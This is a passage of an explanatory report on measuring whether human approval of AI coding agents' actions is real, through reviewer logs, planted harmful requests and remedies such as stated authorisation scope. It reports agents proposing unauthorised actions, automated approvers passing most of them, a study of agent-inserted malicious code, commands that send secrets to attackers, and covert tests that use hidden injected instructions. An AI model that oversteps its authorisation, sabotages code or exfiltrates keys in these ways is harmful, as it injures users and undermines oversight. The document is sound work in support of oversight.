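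The limit is lenient, since it allows no time for thinking and code is harder to read than prose. Timed tests with matched prompts give a better minimum review time, but people have to take the tests, while this limit needs only the log. The limit applies only to approvals, because a reviewer can justify a refusal from one disqualifying detail in the first line but has to rule out problems in the rest before approving.

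Some fast approvals are legitimate. The reviewer may have watched the agent write the script, or approved the identical command ten minutes earlier. The calculation should therefore count only words that were new to the reviewer. A well-organised prompt can also reduce review time, as the ledger did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

Plotting all of a reviewer's decision times can also help. Wu and colleagues did this to screen out careless answers to their survey, which they had designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. The completion times from one recruitment channel fell into two groups, and the researchers discarded answers from that channel that took less than 13 minutes. Two clear groups of decision times in an approval log may likewise separate prompts the reviewer read from those they skipped. They may also separate short prompts from long ones, so the team should compare requests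 of similar length.

A long decision time is much weaker evidence of care than a short one is of rubber-stamping. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That time includes how long the code waited in a queue, so the increase doesn't by itself show that reviewers were taking more care. Similarly, an approval prompt left open while the reviewer is at lunch will record a long decision time.

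### Comparing reviewers, actions and evidence

The reviewers' approval rate in that study also rose, from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: the reviewers had learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they had stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit, arguing that growing trust alone would not have reduced the effort reviewers put into comments.

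That argument is weaker than it seems, because reviewers comment mostly when they object to something, so better code would bring fewer comments and more approvals even if they read as closely as ever. The same reviewers did not become more lenient towards code written by people. This rules out a general loss of standards, but it is equally consistent with habit and with improving agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

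When a team assigns requests at random, differences between reviewers are often easier to interpret than a trend. Chance produces some variation. If everyone refuses 3% of requests, a reviewer with 1,000 requests will usually refuse between 20 and 40. A reviewer who refuses only two is reviewing differently from the others, but the low number doesn't show whether that person is careless or has correctly judged that colleagues refuse too often. In the data from Yu and colleagues, five reviewers approved everything and 52 approved nothing, though some of the 52 may have left comments and let someone else approve.

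Close agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are examining requests, because they may all be approving by default. A more useful test is to send the same requests to two reviewers separately and count how many both refuse. If each refuses 3% of 1,000 requests at random, their refusals will overlap on only about one. If they overlap on 15, the reviewers' decisions clearly depend on something in the requests, though that could be harm or just an unfamiliar file name.

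Yu and colleagues recommend flagging long runs of consecutive approvals for a second look. When few requests are harmful, this would mostly flag good reviewers. The discerning colleague, who catches 80% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones, approves 97.2% of all requests. In a day of 960 requests, this person would average one or two runs of at least 100 approvals.

Refusal rates for each kind of action are better evidence of judgment than the overall rate. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check risky requests (to write, delete or gain higher privileges) more carefully. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues seem less consistent. The share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. People who worked on safety-critical systems did this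 more often than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

A log of refusals by class must cover a long period to be informative, because the most dangerous classes contain few actions. In Anthropic's usage study, 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API appeared irreversible. At that share, the engineer with six agents would see about eight irreversible requests a day. An action in a risky class is also not necessarily harmful. Deleting a folder is risky, but the reviewer should approve it if the user asked for it.

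Careful code review isn't evidence that a developer also reviews approvals carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected the exact changes to files were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. All of these answers are self-reported, so they show what developers believe about their habits.

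Decision time is the most useful part of the log, and the record of which evidence the reviewer opened is the next most useful. If a reviewer approved `python3 setup.py`, the example from Zhong and colleagues, without opening the file, the decision could not have depended on the file's contents unless the reviewer already knew them. To check whether the reviewer could have known them, the team can record whether the file has changed since the reviewer last opened it. A record that the reviewer did open the file is less useful, because opening it takes one click and doesn't mean the reviewer read it.

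Edits are also ambiguous evidence of careful review. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the user and agent shared the writing. They could not tell whether users kept more because the code was better or because they were less critical. A reviewer who edits a command before approving it has evidently read part of it, but may have changed a file name without noticing where the command would send the data.

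### Programmers who looked careful

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows that people can appear careful and still miss a fault. Each of the 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks in two rounds, and each round included one correct solution, one visible failure and one silent defect. The silent defects passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned the programmers that these checks covered only basic functions.

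For example, one task was to total a gym member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking others can observe, such as running tests, reading code or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it. Almost everything in an approval log concerns behavioural oversight.

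Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high after misses as after successes, and it did not become more accurate after they saw their first-round results. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to tell whether they missed a defect.

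Participants also appeared careful, doing something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks. But they examined a risk relevant to the task in only 40, and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 and fixed it in 26. Two more tasks succeeded without a targeted test. Between the first and second rounds, the success rate rose from 28% to 51%, but a log that counted checks would not have shown this improvement, because the share of tasks with extra checking stayed at about 92%.

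Time spent on a task was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code after finding the fault, so the longer time may be a result of success as well as a cause. But time didn't indicate which tasks went well. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on a scheduling task and caught its defect in 8% of cases, while they averaged 6.1 minutes on the refund task and caught its defect in 75% of cases.

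Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they didn't (43%). They may have been reading or thinking, but a pause in a log could also mean that someone had left the room. The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish success from failure.

Sensors did no better at distinguishing participants who resolved defects from those who missed them. Smart glasses tracked where participants looked, and at first those who resolved defects seemed to move their eyes less. But among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, the differences disappeared or reversed. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not separate successes from misses either. The study does not support using cameras or wristbands to verify reviewers' attention.

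Participants may have paid closer attention for a short time after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The first figure comes from only 12 people and the second from six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants did equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, a cluster of refusals just after an incident is weak evidence of how carefully people reviewed actions during the rest of the week.

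These were short exercises with defects the researchers had inserted, and the participants judged finished code instead of pending actions, so the success rates will not carry over to an approval step. But reviewers at an approval step will probably also miss some faults even when they check, since they can open the wrong file or misread the right one.

### What a log can and can't prove

Three findings in a log can prove that approval was nominal, at least for the requests they cover.

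- The reviewer approved faster than anyone could have read the new material on which the decision depended.
- The prompt omitted the deciding fact, and the reviewer neither opened the evidence nor knew it already.
- The reviewer refused nothing over a period in which the team knows that harmful requests arrived.

Any one of these signs shows that the decision can't have depended on whether the request was harmful. The first two can be used without knowing which requests were harmful. Approval rates, differences between reviewers, missing edits and a lack of interruptions are reasons to look closer, but they can't rule this out on their own.

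An approval log can't prove that approval was substantive, because it doesn't record which requests were harmful. Suppose two engineers each answer 960 requests in a day, ten of which are harmful. Both spend 25 seconds on each request, open the same number of files and refuse 27 requests. Their logs look the same even if one refused eight of the harmful requests and the other refused none of them.

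Incidents supply a little of the information missing from approval records. When an approved action later causes damage, the team knows that the reviewer missed at least one harmful request. But a month without incidents may mean that the reviewer stopped every harmful request, that none arrived, or that nobody has noticed the damage yet.

Recording more behaviour would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who pauses, opens files and edits commands may still be looking for the wrong thing, as many of the programmers were. The signs also become less useful once reviewers know about them, since it is easier to wait 30 seconds before approving a request than to spend that time reading it. To measure how often reviewers catch harmful requests, the team needs requests it already knows are harmful.

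## Testing reviewers with planted harmful requests

A planted request is a harmful request that the team writes, inserts into the reviewer's queue and prevents from taking effect. The team knows that every planted request should be refused, so it can measure the reviewer's catch rate directly. Given 20 planted requests, a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful requests would refuse about 16, while one who approves by default would refuse hardly any, even if their logs look the same.

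Like Ben Green, Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act that there should be proof that human overseers prevent harm before anyone relies on them. For an approval step, planting harmful requests is the most direct way to get that proof.

### How airports test baggage screeners

Airport security has used planted threats for at least 20 years. The idea is older. Schwaninger and Wales cite Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed its use with radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The airport version, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The most detailed study of how well it works is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019.

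Airports usually project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags, and this airport aimed for 2.9%. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it was not, staff search the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that if a screener misses a projection, a message appears after a set time.

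The score is the share of projected threats that the screener detects. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect the ability to find real weapons by comparing them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation better had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item, which for an average test would raise the detection rate from 79% to roughly 85%. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

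Screeners detected more of the projected threats than of the real ones, so their scores on projections overstate how many real threats they would catch. Projections may be easier to detect because they can look artificial. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. Each of the two image libraries held about 1,000 images, but these showed only about 250 objects from four angles each, and the airport had to replace only a tenth of the images each year. Average scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than from recognising old images.

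The airport's data also lack a false alarm rate. The system counted every bag that screeners rejected, but many of those contained oversized bottles or laptops that passengers had not taken out. A screener who had simply become more suspicious would get a better score. Some systems avoid this problem by inserting images of whole bags, some with a threat and some without.

### How to plant a request

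For agents, the equivalent of the bag without a threat is a harmless request that closely matches the planted harmful one, as in the matched pairs of the prompt audit. The procedure below assumes the prompt has already passed that audit.

1. **Choose the classes of harm.** Start with actions that cause permanent damage, such as deleting data, sending it outside the company or installing unknown software. Have at least three people label each proposed request independently, and use only those on which they agree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). Leaving out disputed requests makes the test fair but also easier than real work.

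2. **Write the request and its twin.** Take a real request from the log and change one fact. For the table called sessions_old, the harmful version might show that another team's billing program read the table last week, and the twin that nothing has read it for two years. Produce both prompts with the ordinary harness so that the layout and the agent's wording look normal. Then ask a colleague to pick the planted requests out of a mixed set. If the colleague can do so better than by guessing, rewrite them.

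3. **Block the effect twice.** The harness should recognise the planted request by a hidden identifier and run nothing, whatever the answer. The request should also point to a harmless target, such as a dummy table or an address that the company controls, in case the first block fails. If the reviewer answers "yes to all similar commands", record the answer but do not create the permission. Keep the planted request and its answer out of the agent's own session, where they could disrupt its work.

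4. **Tell reviewers about the practice but not the timing.** Explain what the team records, who sees it and what happens to someone who misses a request.

5. **Insert requests at random and at a low rate.** One harmful request in 100 is enough for the engineer with six agents. Draw the times by lot, because a reviewer would soon notice a test every hundredth prompt, and make sure that they include busy hours and the end of the day. Show each reviewer only one version of a pair.

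6. **Record the decision and the reason.** A reviewer who refuses to delete sessions_old because the command contains a spelling mistake has not noticed the billing program. Ask for reasons after a random sample of ordinary decisions as well, or the question itself will give the test away.

7. **Debrief the reviewer.** After a refusal, reveal the test at once, before the reviewer stops the agent or calls the security team. After a miss, explain the same day which fact should have led to a refusal. EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, so the debriefing may improve later reviews.

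Adding one harmful request and one twin per 100 ordinary requests would give the engineer about 19 extra prompts a day. Reviewing them with the ledger prompt would take about 11 minutes.

### How many planted requests are enough

A catch rate from a small test is very uncertain. If the engineer refuses 11 of 20 planted requests, the measured rate is 55%, but the true rate could easily be 40% or 70%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a rate p measured on n requests:

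interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 11 caught out of 20, p is 0.55 and z²/n is 0.192. The interval is centered on (0.55 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192, or 54%, and extends 20 points either way, from 34% to 74%. The table gives the interval for larger tests with the same catch rate. The last column assumes that the engineer gets one planted harmful request for every 100 ordinary ones, or 9.6 a day.

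| Planted requests refused | 95% interval for the catch rate | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 34% to 74% | 2 |
| 22 of 40 | 40% to 69% | 4 |
| 55 of 100 | 45% to 64% | 10 |
| 220 of 400 | 50% to 60% | 42 |

The team needs about four times as many requests to halve the width of the interval. A small test can still expose a very bad approval step. If the engineer refuses none of 20 planted requests, the interval runs from 0% to 16%, and there is little reason to wait for more data.

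The catch rate has to be combined with the false refusal rate, measured on the twins. Suppose the engineer refuses 55 of 100 harmful requests and 8 of 100 twins. Then d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.64. The engineer approves 45% of harmful requests and 92% of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.49, so approval removes about 51% of the risk. With uncertainty in the catch rate alone, that figure could be from 40% to 61%.

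If the engineer had instead refused 55 harmful requests and 52 twins, the approval step would be close to a formality. The engineer would be reacting to the type of action, such as a deletion, rather than to whether it was harmful. A team that planted only harmful requests would have recorded the same 55% catch rate in both cases.

Twenty pairs of requests are often too few to show even whether approval is a formality. If reviewers refuse 11 of 20 harmful requests and 8 of their 20 harmless twins, the refusal rates differ by 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −16 to 46 points. With 100 pairs and the same refusal rates (55% and 40%), the interval runs from about 1 to 29 points.

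Ordinary requests provide a second estimate of the false refusal rate without additional test requests. The engineer answers 9,600 of them over ten days. If the engineer refuses 8.5% and 1% are harmful, refusals of harmful requests account for about 0.55 percentage points, and the false refusal rate is (8.5 − 0.55) ÷ 99, or 8.0%. This estimate is more precise than the one from the twins, but ordinary requests are usually easier to recognise as harmless, and the engineer refuses some of them for reasons unrelated to harm.

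The mix of planted requests also affects the result. Suppose the engineer refuses 90% of harmful deletions but only 20% of harmful package installations. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 55%. If four fifths of real harmful requests are package installations, the true rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90%, or 34%. The team should therefore report each class separately. But 100 planted requests split evenly across four classes leave only 25 per class, and catching 14 of 25 gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 73%.

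Comparing individual reviewers takes even more data. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected threats each screener had to see before differences in scores mostly reflected differences between screeners. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences rather than chance.

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
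|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups or for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the individual. The numbers rose over time because most screeners came to detect nearly everything, so there was little difference between them to measure. The airport figures depend on how much reviewers differ, so they are only a rough guide for agent review, but judging people on small tests is risky in any setting. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% would score below 50% about one time in eight with 20 planted requests, and less than one time in 500 with 200. In the running example, a test with 200 would take about 21 working days.

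### Reversing the machine's recommendation

One way to test reviewers without harmful requests is to change the machine's recommendation while keeping the case the same. An agent that asks for approval always recommends going ahead, so at an approval step this test works best when a monitoring program also gives advice. The team could take 200 harmless requests and randomly label half "low risk" and half "check carefully". If the engineer refuses 2% of the first group and 30% of the second, the label alone accounts for the 28-point difference.

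It makes sense to follow a label that is usually right, so a large difference isn't always a fault. It becomes a concern when reviewers follow the label even though the facts on the screen contradict it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

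The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (AP, 2025) suggests a related check, in which reviewers occasionally make a decision entirely without the algorithm. For an agent, the team could show the engineer the task and the error messages, ask what to do next, and only then reveal the agent's request. An engineer who would never have considered deleting the table has a reason to look at that request more closely.

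The largest experiment of this kind, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes, then play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. These people became the applicants for imaginary jobs and loans, and the researchers trained AI models to predict how well each would perform.

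One version of the AI, called fair, ignored gender and nationality. The other, called generic, used both, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking and randomly assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 to get recommendations from the fair version and 477 to get them from the generic one. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants with AI which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

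The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed both versions equally often, in about 55% of cases. Someone who ignored the advice would agree with it about half the time. Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair version that preference disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men. The generic version also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair version did not remove the existing nationality bias.

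Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, not automation bias. Most would have earned more by following either version every time. They overrode the machine in nearly half of all cases, but they overrode the fair version as often as the discriminatory one, so their overrides did not protect anyone from discrimination. In an approval log, that override rate would still make them look like excellent reviewers.

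Many of the generic version's recommendations matched those a fair system would have made, so the 45% is not a catch rate. The payment also rewarded choosing applicants who performed well, not avoiding discrimination, and in later interviews participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A reviewer paid to prevent harm might respond more strongly to a warning.

### Second reviews and explanations

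Another test is to give some requests to a second reviewer. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person checks the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided. Only parallel review is useful as a test, because a second reviewer who can see an approval may just agree with it.

If two reviewers work independently, the team can estimate a catch rate without planting anything. An expert examines every request that either of them refused and decides which were harmful. The first reviewer's catch rate is then

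requests harmful and refused by both ÷ requests harmful and refused by the second

Suppose the second reviewer refused eight harmful requests and the first refused four of those eight. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate would be about 50%. This estimate is too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, which is likely when they had the same training and see the same prompt.

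This method takes a lot of reviewer time when harmful requests are rare. A second review of 5% of the engineer's requests for ten days would cover 480 requests, of which only about five would be harmful. Reviewing all 9,600 would take about 89 hours with the ledger prompt. Most teams would have time for a full review only of the riskiest classes of action, but those are the classes for which they most need the results.

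Asking a reviewer to explain a past approval takes much less work than planting a harmful request. The team can pick an approval at random, preferably from the same day, and ask the reviewer how they checked it, to help show whether they are out of the loop. The team then gives the same prompt and questions to a colleague who has never seen the request. If the colleague's answers are just as good, the reviewer may have worked out the explanation on the spot.

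People can be frank about poor reviewing when nothing depends on their answer. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their programming experiment, and several recognised only in retrospect that they had accepted an output without evaluating it properly. Reviewers who expect a penalty will probably be less open, so reviewers' explanations are more useful for finding out why an approval step fails than for grading people.

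### Objections to planting requests

Planted requests may differ from real harmful ones, just as projected images of guns differ from real guns. If reviewers recognise some of them as tests, the measured catch rate will be too high. Suppose the engineer recognises one planted request in five and refuses all of those. If the measured catch rate is 55%, the rate for the unrecognised requests is only about 44%. It is safest to treat the measured rate as an upper limit and to check it occasionally with the equivalent of a covert test. To do this, the team can hide an attacker's instructions in a document in a closed test environment, let a real agent read it, and see whether the reviewer refuses the agent's resulting request.

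Planting also makes harm seem more common, which leads people to refuse more readily. In the running example, one planted request in 100 doubles the apparent base rate from 1% to about 2%. Under the formula for the best criterion, a perfectly rational reviewer with a d′ of 1.77 would raise their catch rate from 34% to 49% if a missed harm is as bad as ten needless refusals. Real reviewers would probably change less. If they adjusted as little as the radiologists did in the breast screening study, a catch rate of 60% would rise to about 63%.

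That matters mainly if the team plants requests for two weeks and then stops. As long as the practice continues and reviewers can't tell planted requests from real ones, they will probably apply the same criterion to both, and the extra refusals will include real harmful requests. Airports project threats partly for this reason. Buser and colleagues add that covert tests are still necessary, because screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it hasn't projected one.

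The objection that planted requests damage trust is harder to dismiss. AP recommends what it calls mystery shopping, in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers detect them, but warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm openly. Reviewers who fear a bad score might also refuse anything unusual, though the twins would reveal that. A team can reduce the damage by announcing the practice, using the first months' results only to improve the prompts and the workload, and not judging anyone on fewer than about 200 requests.

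Planted requests may also lower trust in the agent, which is not necessarily bad. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent* describes a Northeastern University study in which most developers missed malicious code that a coding agent had added. They trusted such agents less after the researchers revealed it.

The most serious objection is that a team can plant only the harms it has thought of. Planting more requests of the same kind doesn't help, because a 95% catch rate for leaked passwords doesn't show whether reviewers would catch an attack that nobody on the team has imagined. The team can get ideas from public incident reports. It can also ask an outsider to write a fifth of the planted requests without seeing the existing ones, and score those separately. If reviewers refuse 80% of the familiar kinds but only 30% of the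 outsider's, they have learned the team's list of harms but not how to recognise harm in general. Parallel second reviews also help, because they don't require a list of harms.

### Who already tests approvals this way

No organisation appears to have published catch rates from planted requests in a working approval step for AI agents, but several recommend similar checks. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's guidance on auditing AI, includes mystery shopping among its options. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) presents threat image projection as a way to keep the overseers of automated decisions attentive. Singapore's IMDA, which is responsible for the country's framework on AI agents, asks organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight remains effective.

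Two companies that sell AI products recommend planting known wrong outputs in the review queue, though neither supports its advice with results. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* calls this the only direct test of whether anyone is looking. TinyFish's *Designing Review That Resists Its Own Collapse* advises running such tests continuously and tracking each reviewer separately, because a team's average can hide one person's decline.

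The largest set of decisions on planted agent commands comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Some of the commands would send passwords or keys to an attacker. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 rounds and missed about a third of the threats. The players knew threats were coming and faced no real consequences for mistakes, so their miss rate can't be applied to engineers at work.

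Cost may explain why so few organisations run such tests. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments that test whether overseers detect bad outputs. Checklists are cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass them. Experiments need people trained in research methods, and their results may not hold in another setting or after a change of staff or software. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an experiment if the checklist leaves doubt.

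The case for testing reviewers is stronger for agent approvals than for most other kinds of oversight. Requests already pass through a harness that can insert a planted one, block it and record the reviewer's answer, and the reviewers are already at work. A team would mainly need to write 100 pairs of realistic requests, then new ones as reviewers learn to recognise the old.

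## Repairing, replacing or removing an approval step that fails

The right remedy depends on why the approval step fails. For example, adding detail to the prompt makes matters worse if the reviewer already lacks time, and rest does not help a reviewer whose prompt omits the fact needed to decide.

| Fault | How it shows up | Remedies that address it | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Experts cannot tell matched prompts apart | State what is permitted, add the missing facts, run the command in a copy first | Training, breaks, slower agents |
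| Too little time | Requests arrive faster than anyone can read them | Fewer requests, slower agents, reversible actions, approval of plans | Fuller prompts on their own |
| Lost awareness | The reviewer cannot say what the agent is doing or how to do it by hand | Judging before seeing the machine's view, doing some of the work unaided | Faster prompts |
| Lost attention | The reviewer approves even blatant planted harm | Fewer requests, breaks and rotation, an automated approver | More detail in the prompt |

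### Stating what the agent may do

A reviewer can know exactly what an action will do and still not know whether anyone permitted it. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in automated approvers, AI models that answer approval requests in place of a person. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Many instructions did not specify whose jobs or files the agent could touch.

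The automated approvers gave only nominal approval, letting through between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Claude Code's approver refused 46% of unauthorised actions and 37% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The approvers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code refused unauthorised actions slightly less often than authorised ones.

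Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues therefore added the rule to each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's development files for one project. They then had the approvers judge the same recorded actions again, with and without the added rule.

| Approver | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions refused |
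|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, falling to 8% | 42%, falling to 2% |
| Codex | 92%, falling to 20–26% | 10%, falling to 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, falling to 20% | 29%, falling to 2% |

Letting approvers read the output of the agent's tools helped only when the rule was also stated. In a separate comparison across ten model settings, approvers missed 58% of unauthorised actions with the original requests and 62% when they could also read the tool output. With the rule stated, they missed 9%, and adding the tool output reduced this to 2%.

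These results are a best case, because the added statements contained the same rules the researchers used to label the actions. They also come from models, and people may fill gaps in an instruction differently. But adding the rule also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed an unauthorised action. The engineer in the sessions_old case could have told the agent at the start to leave alone any table that another team's program reads.

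### Asking less often

When reviewers have too little time, the usual remedy is to let routine actions run without approval. Whether this reduces harm depends on how much of the harm comes from those actions.

Suppose the engineer with six agents uses the ledger prompt and would catch 60% of harmful requests in daily work. The engineer has time to read only 63% of the 120 requests an hour, so if the rest are approved unread, about 6.0 of the 9.6 harmful requests a day get through. Suppose a rule then lets 80% of requests run unprompted, including 10% of the harmful ones. The engineer has 24 requests an hour left to read, which takes up 22% of the time. About one harmful action a day runs unprompted and the engineer approves another 3.5, for a total of about 4.4.

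The benefit disappears if the unprompted actions contain 37% of the harm, the same as the share of requests the engineer was already approving unread. Below that figure, there may be a further gain, because people tend to miss a smaller share of harmful cases when those cases are more common. In this example, the harmful share of the remaining requests rises from 1% to 4.5%.

### Rules set in advance

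Another way to reduce prompts is to have users write the rules themselves. Ting Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, August 2026). Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the request.

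One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model passed to them, including all seven that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review, although that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

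This happened mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "allow" rules let 15 run. People were asked to approve the other 199, and they approved 133.

| Group | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
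| Automated review | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Rules set in advance | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Yan warns against treating these rates as a fair comparison. The first two groups saw prompts for all seven actions, but the third saw them only for actions they had assigned to "ask". The third group's figures for private data, for example, exclude anyone strict enough to choose "never" for it. The analysis was also exploratory and can't show why people approved more.

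This selection probably does not explain the whole gap. Even if the third group had refused all 46 overreaching actions that their rules decided, they would have approved 133 of 245 (54%), still well above 40.3%. Part of the group joined later and was not randomly assigned, but the rules did even worse in the original random sample, blocking 25.0 percentage points less than case-by-case approval.

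The result is a reason to avoid "ask" as a default, but not a reason to avoid rules. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate action, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A useful rule decides in advance whether an action is allowed, such as always allowing the test suite to run or never allowing customer records to be sent outside the company. Such rules can be too broad, however. The "never" rules in the study blocked 11 actions that the task required.

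### Slower agents and actions that can be undone

Making the agents wait gives the reviewing engineer more time without hiding any actions, but this helps only if the engineer spends that time reading. With the ledger, the agents would also complete 37% fewer actions that need approval, though this figure was calculated, not measured in a trial.

Making actions reversible is often easier than repairing the approval step, and it limits the damage when a reviewer approves a harmful action. If that damage is no greater than the harm of refusing a safe action, the approval prompt has almost no value, and the team might as well remove it and check the finished work.

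Wu, Chen and colleagues, whose trial runs helped an automated approver recognise dangerous commands, built a complete system around such runs. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the command in the original before the approver decides. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay; otherwise, the system restores the saved copy and tells the agent why the command was refused.

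The researchers compared the new system with six existing systems on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with the new system and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command ran, the rates were 7.8% with the new system and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others.

Restoring a saved copy cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so the system disables the network during a trial run and reports any attempt to connect. This protects the data, but an agent that has to send things will still need some other check. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and a way to undo the action afterwards, though the study did not test this. A countdown is management by exception, so it depends on someone watching, and an undo button helps only if someone notices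 the damage.

### Approving plans instead of steps

A reviewer who approves plans makes one decision per task. If each approval covered a plan of 20 actions, the engineer would get six requests an hour instead of 120 and, at 70% utilisation, have seven minutes for each.

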